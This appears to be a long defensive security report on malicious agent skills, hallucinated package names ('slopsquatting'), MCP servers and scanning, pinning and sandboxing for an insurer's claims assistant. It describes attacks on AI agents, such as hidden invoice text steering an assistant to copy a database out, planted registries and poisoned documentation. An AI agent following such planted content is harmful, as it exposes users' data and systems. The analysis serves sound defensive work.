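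Both teams also scanned public registries, so their results can be used to check the calculation for 100,000 skills. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills on ClawHub, and the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious after trial runs and manual review. Its false-positive rate there was therefore at most 2.8%, compared with about 24% on the benchmark. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Its false-positive rate was at most 0.15%, compared with 5% on the benchmark.

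The harmless skills in these two benchmarks were mostly popular ClawHub listings, which probably do more suspicious-looking things than the average listing. If Sentry's false-positive rate fell by as much as SCS's did, its 23,400 false alarms would shrink to about 2,750, still roughly 17 for every malicious skill it caught. But the rate may not fall that far. A classifier that Holzbauer and colleagues built on GPT-5.3 labelled 38.8% of marketplace skills malicious, far more than any survey has confirmed. Neither registry scan can measure recall, because nobody reviewed the skills that the scanners passed.

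## Experiments on code and package names written by models

A scanner can examine a skill's folder before anyone installs it, but the program that the claims assistant writes to total a roofer's costs doesn't exist until moments before it runs. Generated code can lead to malware by installing a malicious package, sometimes under a name the model invented, by repeating harmful code from a document the model has read, or by downloading and running another program.

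Ordinary mistakes in generated code, such as pasting a company name into a system command or choosing an old library with a known flaw, make a program insecure but not malicious. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time and people 1.64%. Code review and patching deal with such flaws, but a malicious package needs other controls because it can start doing harm while it installs.

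### Fingerprints and new code

A fingerprint lookup recognises only files that somebody has already reported. Suppose hidden text in the invoice leads the assistant to write a program that totals the repair costs and also copies the policy database to an outside address. A signature service would find no match for the program's fingerprint among known malware, because the model has only just written it. If the model wrote the program again, it might rename a variable or add a comment, and either change would produce an unrelated fingerprint. A harmless program would also come back as "unknown", so the insurer couldn't use the result to tell the two apart. Blocking unknown files would block every program the assistant writes.

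The lookup becomes useful again if the new program downloads an old file. The Mac malware from the ClawHub campaign has the same fingerprint whether a person or a newly written program fetches it. The insurer has to check the file after the download finishes and before anything runs it. Even then, an attacker can defeat the check by giving each victim a slightly different copy.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes guards that apply the same idea to packages. They wrap the package manager, the program that downloads and installs packages, and can block any package that a malware database flags, even if the code that requests it is new.

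### How attackers use invented names

A model writing code usually produces package names from patterns in its training text without checking the registry, so it can recommend a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, note which missing packages they recommend, and register malware under those names. A developer or agent that follows the same recommendation then installs the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this "slopsquatting" in 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*.

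*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that registering a package name on PyPI or npm takes only an email address, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Checking that a package exists is therefore a weak defence, because an attacker can register a name that a model invented.

Two harmless packages registered under names that models had invented attracted downloads. In an experiment published in 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept giving in place of the real huggingface_hub. It recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the mistaken install command into the documentation of one of its projects. The other name, react-codeshift, seems to combine two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に*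 (2026) reports that it appeared in agent skills written by a model and spread to 237 GitHub repositories. A researcher at Aikido Security registered the name to keep attackers from using it, and the package was then downloaded, though some downloads may have been automated.

There is less evidence of criminal use. Root.cz reports that Koi linked the package names in PhantomRaven, a malware campaign Koi described in October 2025, to slopsquatting.

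### How often models invent names

The best-known measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security 2025. The team gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. About half of the tasks were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model twice which packages the task required. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

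The 576,000 code samples yielded 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones.

The researchers also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the repeatable names by asking the same question several times. But 81% of the distinct names came from only one model, so most registrations would affect users of a single model.

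These models are now old. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave did not exist, and DeepSeek, the one open model, did no worse than the others. These rates are only loosely comparable with those from 2024, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models to list packages.

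The first versions of Churilov's study reported higher rates, 4.6% to 6.1%, which still circulate. Those versions used an outdated list of packages and counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. The revised study checked each name against the live registries in November.

The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. Registries' rules block only some invented names. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, 25 (about 1%) had a registered package within about six months, and at least one of those packages was malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, which may belong to researchers or honest developers. At least 23 more names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries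 removed.

Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented name. If 3% of the claims assistant's programs did, and someone had registered packages under 1% of those names, roughly one program in 3,000 would install a stranger's package by mistake. Only some of those packages would be malicious. This estimate is probably too low if attackers target the names that models repeat most, and too high if the assistant checks the registry first.

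Smaller models invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, published in August 2026, tested small and larger models from three open families. Of the package names the small models produced, 38% to 48% were invented, compared with 18% to 28% for the larger models. An insurer that runs a small model on its own server to protect customer data would face a higher risk of getting invented names.

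Users can also introduce a false package name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking for help with a named npm package that did not exist, and 16 responded as if it existed. One answer included an install command, usage examples and a security tip.

### Agents that can check a registry

An agent can look up a package before installing it. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports a test on 100 tasks in which coding agents with web search invented about half as many package names as models answering alone. The agents still invented one or two on some complicated requests. The test was small, and TrendAI sells security products.

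Sharma and colleagues recorded when newer agents perform such lookups. They gave 60 programming tasks, three times each, to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On npm and PyPI tasks, the agents mostly used commands that fetch the latest version from the registry, and they never requested an outdated one. GitHub Actions, a service for automating software projects, has no such command, and both agents relied on memory there and gave an outdated version in all 30 runs. For Java libraries, Claude checked the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

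The researchers counted outdated versions, which are ordinary flaws, and built the tasks around very popular packages that models are unlikely to misname. The results still suggest that agents check reliably when their usual tools do it for them, and much less reliably when they have to decide to check.

YUL, the researchers' own tool, makes the check compulsory. It checks every dependency an agent declares against the registry and rejects names that don't exist. In one trial the researchers told Claude Code to add a non-existent package without looking it up. The agent complied, and YUL blocked the change. YUL would have accepted the package if an attacker had already registered its name.

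### Tests with planted packages

Bagmar and Saraf tested how often coding agents install something malicious that a project's own files recommend. They prepared small Python projects and changed only the documentation and set-up files, then asked each agent to set up the project and install its dependencies. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses, the programs that pass a model's commands to the computer. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything.

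| What the researchers planted | Runs in which the agent avoided it |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| A plausible variant, such as a name without its hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Set-up instructions that add an unknown registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| The same kind of registry, hidden in the list of packages | 25 of 90 (28%) |
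| A version with a known vulnerability (an ordinary flaw) | 0 of 270 (0%) |

The agents were much better at spotting a bad package name than a bad registry. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because security advisories in the training data often mention misspelled names, whereas companies routinely add extra registries for legitimate reasons. The study tested each registry attack with a single example, run ten times per combination, so the percentages could change with other examples.

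The harness mattered as much as the model. When the extra registry was on the same computer, Claude Opus 4.8 refused it in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the registry was at an outside address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused it in all ten Copilot CLI runs but in none of the ten Claude Code runs. In its successful runs on the first attack, Opus downloaded the package without installing it, read the code and found that it would send out the computer's secret keys.

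In a separate demonstration, researchers registered an unclaimed package name that online documentation already pointed to, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

### Warnings, reviews and compulsory checks

Instructions helped only with the danger they mentioned. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific advice to examine package sources. The models detected the hidden registry in 0 of 15 runs without advice and in 14 of 15 with the most specific advice. But the same models had caught that attack in 9 of 30 runs without advice in the main experiment, so the advice may have helped less than these results suggest. None of this advice led the models to refuse the vulnerable version, but an instruction to check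 versions raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

Sonnet installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a security review, Sonnet identified the package every time, but the package's code had already run.

The researchers also built a check that runs before each install command, whatever the model decides. It examines the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It stopped 10 of 11 attacks, but they designed it with these attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse on others. It wrongly flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. It missed the error message that recommended a real but unrelated package, which the models always refused to install, so the check and the models' own refusals work better together than separately. The check reads only the install command, so an agent that installs packages by another route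 bypasses it.

A model can also mistake messages from a compulsory check for prompt injection. DeepSeek sometimes did this with YUL's corrections, because they named versions newer than its training data and OpenCode didn't identify where they came from. Claude Code labels such messages as feedback from an installed check, and Claude never made this mistake.

### Code copied from documents

A model that reads an example program often adapts it. If a guide to reading repair estimates contains sample code with a harmless-looking "logging" step that sends each file to an outside server, the model may copy that step into its own program. The guide doesn't need to contain instructions to the model, so a prompt injection filter may not flag it.

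Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which explicit instructions to run a harmful payload never succeeded under strong defences. The same payload succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts when it was placed in documentation that the agent reused. A search for known byte patterns might recognise the harmful lines if the model copied them exactly, but could miss them if the model rewrote the example to suit the task.

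### Code that fetches more code

A short generated program can contain no payload, only a line that downloads and runs a script. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the script, like the cloned Paperclip skills, can become malicious after someone has reviewed it. Installing a package without specifying a version carries a similar risk, because an attacker can publish a malicious version after the review.

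The simplest rule for the claims assistant is that a program may not run anything it has downloaded. If a task needs a download, the insurer can store a reviewed copy and let programs use only that copy.

### Approved registries

The insurer can run its own registry containing only approved packages, so that trying to install a package with an invented name produces an error. Spracklen and colleagues considered curated lists more effective than checking that a name exists, but blunt and in constant need of updating.

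The private registry has to replace the public one. If the package manager searches both, an attacker can publish a package on the public registry with the same name as an internal one and a higher version number, and Python's installer, pip, picks the higher version. One of Bagmar and Saraf's attacks was similar. The project needed an extra registry for one unusual package, and that registry also offered a malicious "version 99" of a popular testing tool.

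Agents should not be able to add registries themselves. Bagmar and Saraf recommend blocking any unknown source, including those named in a project's files, until a person approves it.

### Pinned versions

Pinning a package means specifying an exact version, ideally with its fingerprint, so that every later installation uses the same files. Fingerprints work well here because the insurer is comparing a package with one it has already chosen. A pin would have kept an insurer on the harmless version of postmark-mcp. But pinning doesn't help with the first choice, and if that package is malicious, every later installation will be too.

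Pinned versions also keep their ordinary flaws, which YUL addresses by requiring the newest release. That rule can create a different security risk, because an attacker may have just published the newest release.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, stops a package manager from installing a release until it has been public for a set time, so that others can find any malware first. Santos-Grueiro (2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*) reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages, including the Nx compromise. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have blocked 40.

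Those incidents all became public, and most involved popular packages that many people watch. Malware published under an invented name may have few users and go unnoticed for longer, and its owner can wait until the period ends. The figure of 36 out of 41 is therefore good evidence about hijacked packages but weak evidence about packages with invented names.

Since version 11, the package manager pnpm has by default waited one day before installing a new release. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* states that it will not install releases less than a day old, but Santos-Grueiro found that the default allows one if no older release fits the request. The default would therefore let through a package that an attacker registered this morning, because all its releases are new. Setting the period explicitly makes the wait strict. Two other package managers have offered similar settings, npm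 since 2026 and Yarn since version 4.10.0, according to mcollina in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

Waiting also delays security fixes, so the insurer needs a way to approve an urgent update early. A tool like YUL could work with the waiting period if it required the newest release that has passed it.

### Checking code before it runs

The insurer can examine a generated program without running it. Python can convert the program's text into a list of its operations, and a checker can search that list for imports, network connections, install commands and attempts to start other programs. This works on code nobody has seen before because it depends on what the code would do, not on whether someone has reported it.

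The claims assistant is an easy case because a program that totals repair costs needs only arithmetic and the figures from the invoice. The checker could allow a short list of operations and reject everything else, much as the Linux kernel accepts only extensions that it can prove safe. A list of forbidden operations would be weaker because Python offers many indirect ways to reach the same function. A general coding agent is much harder to restrict this way because its legitimate programs often install packages and contact servers.

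A language model can also check the program against the task, as Opus did when it read the package before installing it. The reviewer should receive the insurer's original request and not the invoice, because an attacker may have written the invoice.

Neither kind of review covers the libraries the program imports. A two-line program that calls an approved spreadsheet library looks harmless, but its safety depends on the thousands of lines inside that library. Checking the generated code therefore works best with a short list of pinned packages and a sandbox for whatever the checks miss.

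## Inspection in deployed systems

Benchmarks test a scanner on a fixed set of files, but a marketplace has to decide about each new file as it arrives, sometimes without a scanner result. An approved component may also change later. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, has described its process in unusual detail. Its figures mostly cover what its scanners flagged, so they can't show how many malicious skills got through.

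### ClawHub's checks since February 2026

After attackers flooded ClawHub with malicious skills, the marketplace began sending every published skill to VirusTotal. OpenClaw described the steps when it announced the partnership:

1. **Packaging:** ClawHub puts the skill's files into a zip archive with fixed compression and timestamps, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes. The archive also includes the publisher's details and the version history.
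2. **Fingerprint:** ClawHub computes the archive's fingerprint with a standard method, SHA-256.
3. **Lookup:** If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that fingerprint, ClawHub receives the verdict immediately.
4. **Analysis:** Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive for a fresh scan. Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool built on Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and any scripts they refer to, then summarises what the skill would do.
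5. **Verdict:** ClawHub approves skills that Code Insight judges benign. It adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and it blocks downloads of malicious ones.
6. **Rescan:** ClawHub scans every active skill again each day.

The archive includes the publisher's details, so a known malicious skill uploaded from a new account would have a new fingerprint. Most new skills therefore need the full analysis. Daily rescans help because antivirus products are updated to recognise malware that nobody had reported when it was published, but rescans can't remove copies already installed.

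ClawHub soon stopped relying on VirusTotal's verdict alone. By early March it also had its own language-model review, ClawScan, which produced the verdict on one skill's audit page, *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026). ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, in a May 2026 copy kept on GitHub by another developer, describes holding new uploads until a language model has reviewed them and treating Code Insight's verdict as advice. In June, OpenClaw announced that it had added NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector. In the June version of ClawScan, an OpenAI Codex agent receives the output of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own pattern rules, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The agent labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious before ClawHub lists it. According to ClawHub, ClawScan does not run the skill, so it can miss behaviour that appears only during use.

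The operators published the verdicts on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. The table combines two sets of figures from *ClawHub Security Signals*.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Share that at least one scanner had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 36.6% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 79.1% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 75.7% |

The Codex agent's verdicts often differed from the scanners' results. It passed more than 15,000 skills that at least one scanner had flagged. It also labelled as malicious 50 skills that no scanner had flagged, based on their origin, metadata and moderation history. ClawScan judged one skill suspicious rather than malicious, even though SkillSpector had reported 173 findings for it.

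The three scanners rarely agreed. All three flagged only 468 of the same skills, and no pair agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. OpenClaw says this is because each scanner looks for a different kind of danger, so it wants a model to weigh their results. That fits the finding that VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious group and SkillSpector most of the suspicious group. But the scanners would also rarely agree if each raised many unrelated false alarms, and the dataset has no human verdicts to distinguish the two explanations.

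Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team, searched the ClawHub marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had missed and people could still download. Two delivered credential-stealing Mac malware through a fake prerequisite, the same trick that more than 300 skills had used in the February campaign. ClawHub's audit had given one of these two a "Pass" and the other no verdict. Two more were financial schemes, one of which answered questions about banks and brokers with links that earned its publisher a commission.

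ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate, and its employer sells competing protection. Still, missing a known trick three months after it was exposed is a worse sign than missing a new one.

ClawHub's scanning process has kept changing. The September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal and ClawScan's own analysis. The late-November version omits VirusTotal without explanation, though VirusTotal may still run in the background. If ClawHub has dropped it, the marketplace has lost the scanner that flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills.

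OpenClaw also publishes ClawScan as a free program so researchers can run the marketplace's settings and propose improvements. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) explains that maintainers test accepted proposals on the public part of SkillTrustBench. That part has only 556 cases, so repeated tuning could improve the score without improving detection on ClawHub. Attackers can also run the program to test a skill before they publish it.

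Other marketplaces check much less. Ox Security submitted a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces as a test, and nine accepted it without review. GitHub's registry blocked it.

### Checks on the user's machine

A registry's scan doesn't cover files that an agent downloads from elsewhere or writes itself. In April 2026 VirusTotal (2026) described two experimental plugins that check such files. They are community projects, not official products.

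The first, VT-sentinel, works with OpenClaw. It watches the folders where an agent usually puts files, such as the downloads folder, and scans new files as they appear. It can quarantine files that VirusTotal already lists as malicious and block suspicious programs from running.

The second plugin works with an agent called Hermes. Whenever the agent is about to write a file or run code, the plugin computes a fingerprint, looks it up and records the verdict. Before the next call to the language model, it adds a short summary of recent files and verdicts to the input. The model can then take a bad verdict into account without requesting it, although nothing forces it to.

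VirusTotal published no detection rates for either plugin. Both should work well against known malware an agent downloads, but much less well against code the agent has just written. They should also work much less well against a new malicious skill, because by default VT-sentinel looks up only the fingerprints of instruction files.

SkillGate, the research tool that Yang and colleagues released in July 2026, reads the instructions themselves. It runs on the developer's computer between the agent and its MCP servers, and it also intercepts a common command for installing skills. The check has three stages:

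1. **Patterns:** SkillGate searches the text for 530 patterns associated with attacks. If it finds none, it lets the skill through without calling a model.
2. **Excerpts:** Around each match it takes about 500 characters on either side, up to a total of 8,000 characters.
3. **Judgement:** A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, reads the excerpts and returns "safe", "suspicious" or "malicious" with a confidence score. SkillGate blocks a skill that the model confidently calls malicious. It quarantines a suspicious one for a person to review, or only warns if the model's confidence is low.

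The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that people had written for the benchmark. Averaged over three runs, it caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17. Two-thirds of the files never reached the model. This and the use of short excerpts cut the text sent to the model by 77% compared with sending whole files.

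The savings came with some loss of recall. The patterns alone missed 15 of the 150 malicious skills, and the model then cleared about 20 more that the patterns had caught. When the model read every file in full, recall rose only to 80.4% and the false-positive rate to 1.76%, so sending excerpts lowered recall only slightly. In the registry of 100,000 skills used earlier, 160 of them malicious, SkillGate's rates would produce about 123 correct flags and 1,130 false alarms.

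Those rates may not hold in practice. The researchers assumed an attacker who doesn't know about SkillGate, but its patterns are public. The installation check reads only the skill's Markdown files, so it would not read a malicious Python script in the same folder. Yang and colleagues call the tool deployable but report no results from a company that uses it.

### Failures, private files, delay and review

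Anyone who puts a scanner into service has to make several choices that a benchmark leaves out. The three systems made them differently.

| | ClawHub | VirusTotal's plugins | SkillGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the file | ClawHub and its scanners, before the skill becomes public | VirusTotal receives some files and only fingerprints of others | The model's provider receives excerpts |
| Delay | Not reported for ordinary scans | Not reported | 0.8 seconds on average |
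| If the check fails | The listing shows "Pending" or "Error" | The Hermes plugin lets the agent continue | Not reported |
| Who handles a warning | The person installing the skill | The agent or its user | Whoever reviews the quarantine folder |

When the scanner is unreachable, a check that lets work continue fails open, and one that stops the work fails closed. The Hermes plugin fails open by default. Users can turn on blocking, but it covers only exact fingerprints that VirusTotal has already flagged. Failing open keeps the agent useful during an outage, but it also lets an attacker bypass the check by interrupting the connection to the scanner.

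Failing closed causes the insurer little disruption in most cases. An employee who wants a new skill can wait until tomorrow. If a customer uploads storm photographs during an outage, the application can confirm receipt and leave the files unopened until the scanner returns. Failing closed is more disruptive for an agent that writes dozens of files during one task, so the insurer may prefer to let that work continue inside a sandbox.

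A scanner can also return a result without having examined everything. One of Unit 42's five skills contained a file that many scanners would have skipped, and VirusTotal reported it clean. As with Hugging Face's "Safe" labels on files that no scanner could read, the absence of findings was not evidence of safety. AI-Infra-Guard can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub now rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. In its diagnostic tests, OpenClaw records a missing result as unknown, not as zero findings.

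Uploading a skill from a public marketplace exposes no secrets, but a customer's invoice contains a name, an address and perhaps bank details. The Hermes plugin uploads programs automatically so that other researchers can study new malware. It never automatically uploads source code or text, asks before uploading archives, and excludes files that usually hold passwords or keys. VT-sentinel asks for consent before uploading PDFs and office documents.

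Sending only a fingerprint protects the contents, but it is nearly useless for the claims assistant. Every customer's photograph is a new file, so VirusTotal will have no record of its fingerprint, whether or not the file is malicious. The insurer therefore needs a scanner that runs on its own servers, or a contract that keeps uploaded files private. SkillGate's design also risks exposing private content, though less of it, because its excerpts may include internal instructions. It can use a model on the user's own computer, but the researchers didn't test that option.

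**How much delay is acceptable.** SkillGate took about 0.14 seconds for a file with no suspicious patterns and 2.2 seconds for one that needed the model. That delay would hardly matter when installing a skill. If the insurer also checked every tool reply, a task with 50 tool calls would take about 40 seconds longer.

A marketplace can use slower checks because it scans each version once for all users. But ClawScan still sometimes fails to finish. OpenClaw's diagnostic tests allow 15 minutes per scan, and their examples include a skill with one file of under 8 kilobytes that had timed out in production.

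ClawHub runs ClawScan on thousands of new releases a day. At the rate in its dataset, ClawScan would label 378 of every 1,000 "suspicious". Reviewing those 378 at five minutes each would take more than 31 hours, so ClawHub leaves most of the decision about a flagged skill to the person installing it.

ClawHub's advice can be specific. On the page for Claw Secure Auditor, it warns that the skill asks for a VirusTotal key although its code never contacts VirusTotal, and recommends asking the author why. But more than a third of skills carry a warning, so people will probably learn to click past it. ClawHub's paper cites studies in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed such warnings.

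Automatic blocking would avoid that problem only if the scanner were rarely wrong. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes a small firm that ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on the 53 skills it already used. The scanner flagged 39 and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from the makers of the firm's tools. This was a single trial in the scanner's weaker mode, but it supports ClawHub's decision to use SkillSpector's findings as advice.

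False alarms can also harm honest publishers. Under the May rules, if ClawHub's pattern rules flagged one skill as malicious, the marketplace hid everything by the same publisher until an administrator lifted the hold. Publishers can reduce the risk by adding a note that explains unusual behaviour, but ClawScan reads these notes, and an attacker can write a plausible one too. Ray's work on judges suggests that extra information improves a verdict only if the attacker can't write it.

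The insurer's own workload is small enough for a person to read every warning. This reviewer should not be the person who wants the skill, and the skill should not be installed until the reviewer has decided.

### Pinned fingerprints

The insurer can pin an approved skill, as it would a package, by recording its fingerprint and rejecting any later copy that differs. This would have blocked the altered Paperclip skills for anyone who had pinned the harmless versions.

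The fingerprint has to cover the whole folder, including scripts and reference files, because an attacker can change those and leave the main instructions untouched. Packages that the skill installs need their own pins. Even then, a skill may fetch material each time someone uses it. In the commission scheme that Unit 42 found, the skill downloaded its list of financial products from the publisher's server before it answered any question. The publisher could therefore change the recommendations without changing the files in the folder or their fingerprint.

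An application can also pin the tool definitions an MCP server gives the model. It stores a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and argument schema, and asks for new approval if any of them changes. This would catch the demonstrated attack in which a server replaced a harmless description with a malicious one after its second use, but not a change to the server's code that left the description the same.

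### What a signature proves

A digital signature gives some information about a first download or a genuine update, where a pin can't help. The publisher creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Signing software uses the secret key and the file's fingerprint to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that someone with the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

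A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. The developer of postmark-mcp published both the harmless and the malicious versions, and could have signed both with the same key. A valid signature also doesn't show that the key belongs to the company the insurer has in mind. Whoever cloned Paperclip could have signed the clone, so the check has to name the expected publisher. An official-looking name is not enough to identify that publisher. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports on third-party skills that appeared under such names.

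Stolen keys are another weakness. In the Nx compromise, attackers obtained the token that authorised new releases. If a signing key had been stored in the same place, they could have signed their malware as well. Signatures also need to cover the libraries that a program loads, since TrojanPony's signed updater loaded an unsigned one.

Signing a model also requires care because a model usually consists of several files: the weights, the settings and sometimes code. The signing tool can compute a fingerprint for each file and sign the complete list. Before loading the damage-estimation model, the insurer's server would recompute the fingerprints and refuse the model if a file had changed or an unlisted file, such as an extra pickle, had appeared. The signature protects against tampering between the publisher and the server, but a signed pickle can still run code when it loads, and a signed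 file of numbers can still give bad estimates.

The insurer can also sign models itself, because the publisher's signature shows where a new version came from but not whether anybody at the insurer approved it. After its staff have tested a version on an isolated machine, they sign it with the company's own key, and production servers load only models with that signature.

ClawHub has taken some of these steps. Its Skill Cards, introduced in June, show each skill's publisher, origin, capabilities and ClawScan results. ClawHub confirms these details itself instead of relying on the publisher's description. For some plugins, it also provides a fingerprint that lets OpenClaw confirm that a download matches the copy stored in the marketplace. Signing was still only a proposed last step when ClawHub's operators described the process in June.

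### Code on the publisher's server

The insurer can't use pins or signatures to check a program it never receives. If the publisher of the weather service runs the MCP server on its own machines, the claims assistant gets only tool descriptions and replies. The publisher could show reviewers clean, signed source code and run something else, or run the clean code for most customers and a different program for one. Some processors can produce a signed statement of which program they have loaded, but the publisher would have to use such hardware and let outsiders inspect the program.

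An encrypted connection can show that the assistant has reached the right web address, but not which program answers there, and the address can change owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that Ox Security examined 5,095 addresses from three MCP registries and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale. A buyer could put a malicious server at an address that AI applications were still configured to trust.

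This problem affects the 67% of MCP servers in Ox's later survey that ran on the publisher's machines. The insurer can avoid it by running a weather server itself from a reviewed copy. If it has to use the publisher's server, it should send only a date and a postcode, and treat the reply as untrusted text.

### Attacks at first release and later changes

Pinning would matter less if attackers rarely changed a component after approval. Ox's survey somewhat supports that view. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version Ox observed. Pinning that version would have preserved the attack, so the insurer's only chance to refuse those servers was at the first inspection.

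The 82% probably overstates how many servers were malicious from the start. Ox collected its data between July and October 2026, so a server that turned malicious in May would count as malicious when first seen. Ox also can't inspect the code on publishers' machines, so a later change there could go unnoticed.

A count of servers also gives each one equal weight. A malicious server does no harm until someone installs it, whereas one that turns malicious after months of working normally already has users and access to their data. postmark-mcp had users when its developer added the code that stole data. So the first inspection probably rejects more malicious components, but pinning protects the components the insurer already depends on.

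The first inspection fails when the scanner misjudges the component, which the benchmarks suggest is common, while a pin fails when the insurer updates without reviewing the change. Reviewing an update is usually easier than the first inspection because the reviewer reads only the changes. The insurer should therefore spend most of its effort on the first approval, then require a review of every later change.

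### Official guidance in 2026

The NSA's (2026) guidance on MCP, released on 20 May, places much of the burden on the people who build and run MCP systems. The agency says secure defaults have to come from careful implementation, good coding practice, clearer specifications and better validation tools. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited logging among the problems the guidance covers.

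McClellan, in *What is the NSA MCP security baseline?*, a post for the software company Speakeasy, draws four requirements from it:

- Cryptographic protection against altered messages.
- The least privilege that each tool call needs.
- Tamper-evident records of every action an agent takes.
- Chains of trust between clients, gateways and servers.

Protecting messages shows that nobody changed a reply on its way to the insurer, but it doesn't stop a dishonest server from sending false information. The records matter most when a check has missed something. If a daily rescan flags a skill a month after installation, the insurer needs the records to work out which files the skill read and where it sent them.

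OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now has lists for agent skills and for MCP. MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026* reports that every item on the MCP list corresponds to a real incident. ClawScan uses the Agentic Skills Top 10 to review skills, checking for risks such as prompt injection, exposed credentials and excessive permissions. The Top 10 gives reviewers a common vocabulary but doesn't set a threshold for rejecting a skill. ClawHub's operators say they sorted their own findings into OWASP's categories and that the labels are not official.

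The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. ClawHub's operators cite it for the idea that trustworthiness is something an organisation governs and measures, not a property that a system either has or lacks. That is a reason not to treat a "Pass" as permanent. The insurer would record who approved a skill, on what evidence and for which version, and reopen the decision when any of these changed.

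*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from six national agencies, puts more weight on an agent's privileges than on the verdict about any one component. If ClawHub passes a malicious skill by mistake and the insurer installs it, the agent's privileges determine how much harm the skill can do.

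## Sandboxes, network limits and approval prompts

Containment is meant to limit the damage if ClawHub and the insurer's reviewer both miss a malicious skill and the claims assistant runs its script. Most of the public evidence about containment comes from companies that make coding agents. These agents run commands all day on computers that hold passwords and source code.

### What a sandbox shares with the host

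The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs request files, memory and network connections from it through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host (the computer they run on) a confined program can still reach.

A process sandbox runs a program directly on the host, under rules that the kernel enforces. On Linux, Landlock limits which files the program can open, and seccomp blocks system calls it doesn't need. On a Mac, Seatbelt does both. The rules also apply to any programs that the sandboxed program starts.

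A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections, so the host's files are hidden unless someone shares them. The program still uses the host's kernel, and a bug there could let the program escape. gVisor, a stricter kind of container, handles most system calls itself and passes few on to the host.

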